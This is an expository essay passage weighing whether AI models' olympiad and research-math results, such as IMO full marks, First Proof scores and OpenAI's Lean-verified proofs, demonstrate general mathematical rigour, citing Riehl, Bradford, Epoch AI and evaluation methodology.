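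To test a claim about how a model is used, researchers have to keep the same model and change the procedure. *MathArena* did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the IMC, where Huang and Yang's loop brought the model close to full marks. Its lower score without the loop was therefore largely due to using single attempts. The same loop helped much less on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, so the model was the main limit there.

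A claim about language models in general would need evidence from models that differ in training, size and thinking time. Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models, but most came from a few companies, and developers at the time relied heavily on problems with short answers. The models' failures were therefore closer to one observation than to eleven independent ones. The same caution applies to Kimi K3's zero on ten research problems, especially since GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them with one call each.

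### Whether full marks show general rigour

The opposite conclusion, that a model with full marks at the IMO can reason rigorously in general, depends on some of the same assumptions. It assumes that six contest problems represent mathematical reasoning as a whole and that success on them carries over to other tasks.

After the gold-medal scores of 2025, Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that olympiad problems take hours, while a research problem can take nine years. She quoted Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". She had also found that chatbots were usually right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier. Every model she asked wrongly assumed that a theory from ordinary categories carries over unchanged to infinite-dimensional ones.

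Another reservation is that olympiad problems can be solved with techniques that a well-prepared school student knows, whereas a model has been trained on far more text than any student has read. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports this objection and rejects it. Bradford, a high school student, invented a problem and took about forty minutes to solve it. GPT-6 found a much cleaner solution by a different approach in about three minutes. Because the problem was new, the model could not have looked up the answer, although the techniques may have been in its training data.

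Bradford still considers solving problems a narrow part of olympiad mathematics. In Bradford's experience, models are much worse at writing good problems than at solving them. A perfect IMO score wouldn't show that weakness, because the IMO doesn't test problem writing.

Another concern in 2025 was that the companies had not disclosed how much computation they used, so nobody outside them could tell whether a gold medal reflected an ability that was affordable to use or a very expensive search. Riehl also noted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that what AI can do depends on how people test it.

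Research results in 2026 answered several of these reservations. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of First Proof's ten research problems. In October, the best system solved nine of a new ten. The solutions to those problems were still fairly short, at most 12 pages. But OpenAI also used an internal model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

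In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a wide range of further results from that model. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs, which partly meets Riehl's demand for formal verification. It also disclosed that the average result had used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and released statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, which readers need to work out a success rate.

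A model can discover new theorems without being reliably rigorous. A mathematician can publish the proofs that pass Lean and discard the rest, but a user who asks one question gets one answer, which may be wrong. GPT-5.4's results on USAMO 2026 and BrokenArXiv showed how large the gap between finding proofs and being reliably rigorous can be. Nobody has reported BrokenArXiv scores for the models that got full marks at the IMO, so it is unclear whether they are less likely to offer proofs of false statements.

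It is also uncertain whether rigour in mathematics carries over to other subjects. Epoch AI thought the 2025 gold medals were relevant to any field where a computer cannot easily check the work but experts can recognise good work. A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* disagreed, arguing that anyone can in principle check a proof by translating it into a formal language, so training could have given the model something like an internal proof checker. No such checker exists for an AI agent's behaviour in the real world, which was the commenter's main concern. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from other language models' judgements and not from a formal checker, which gives Epoch AI's view some support. But those judgements were about proofs, where experts usually agree on whether a step follows, unlike in many other fields.
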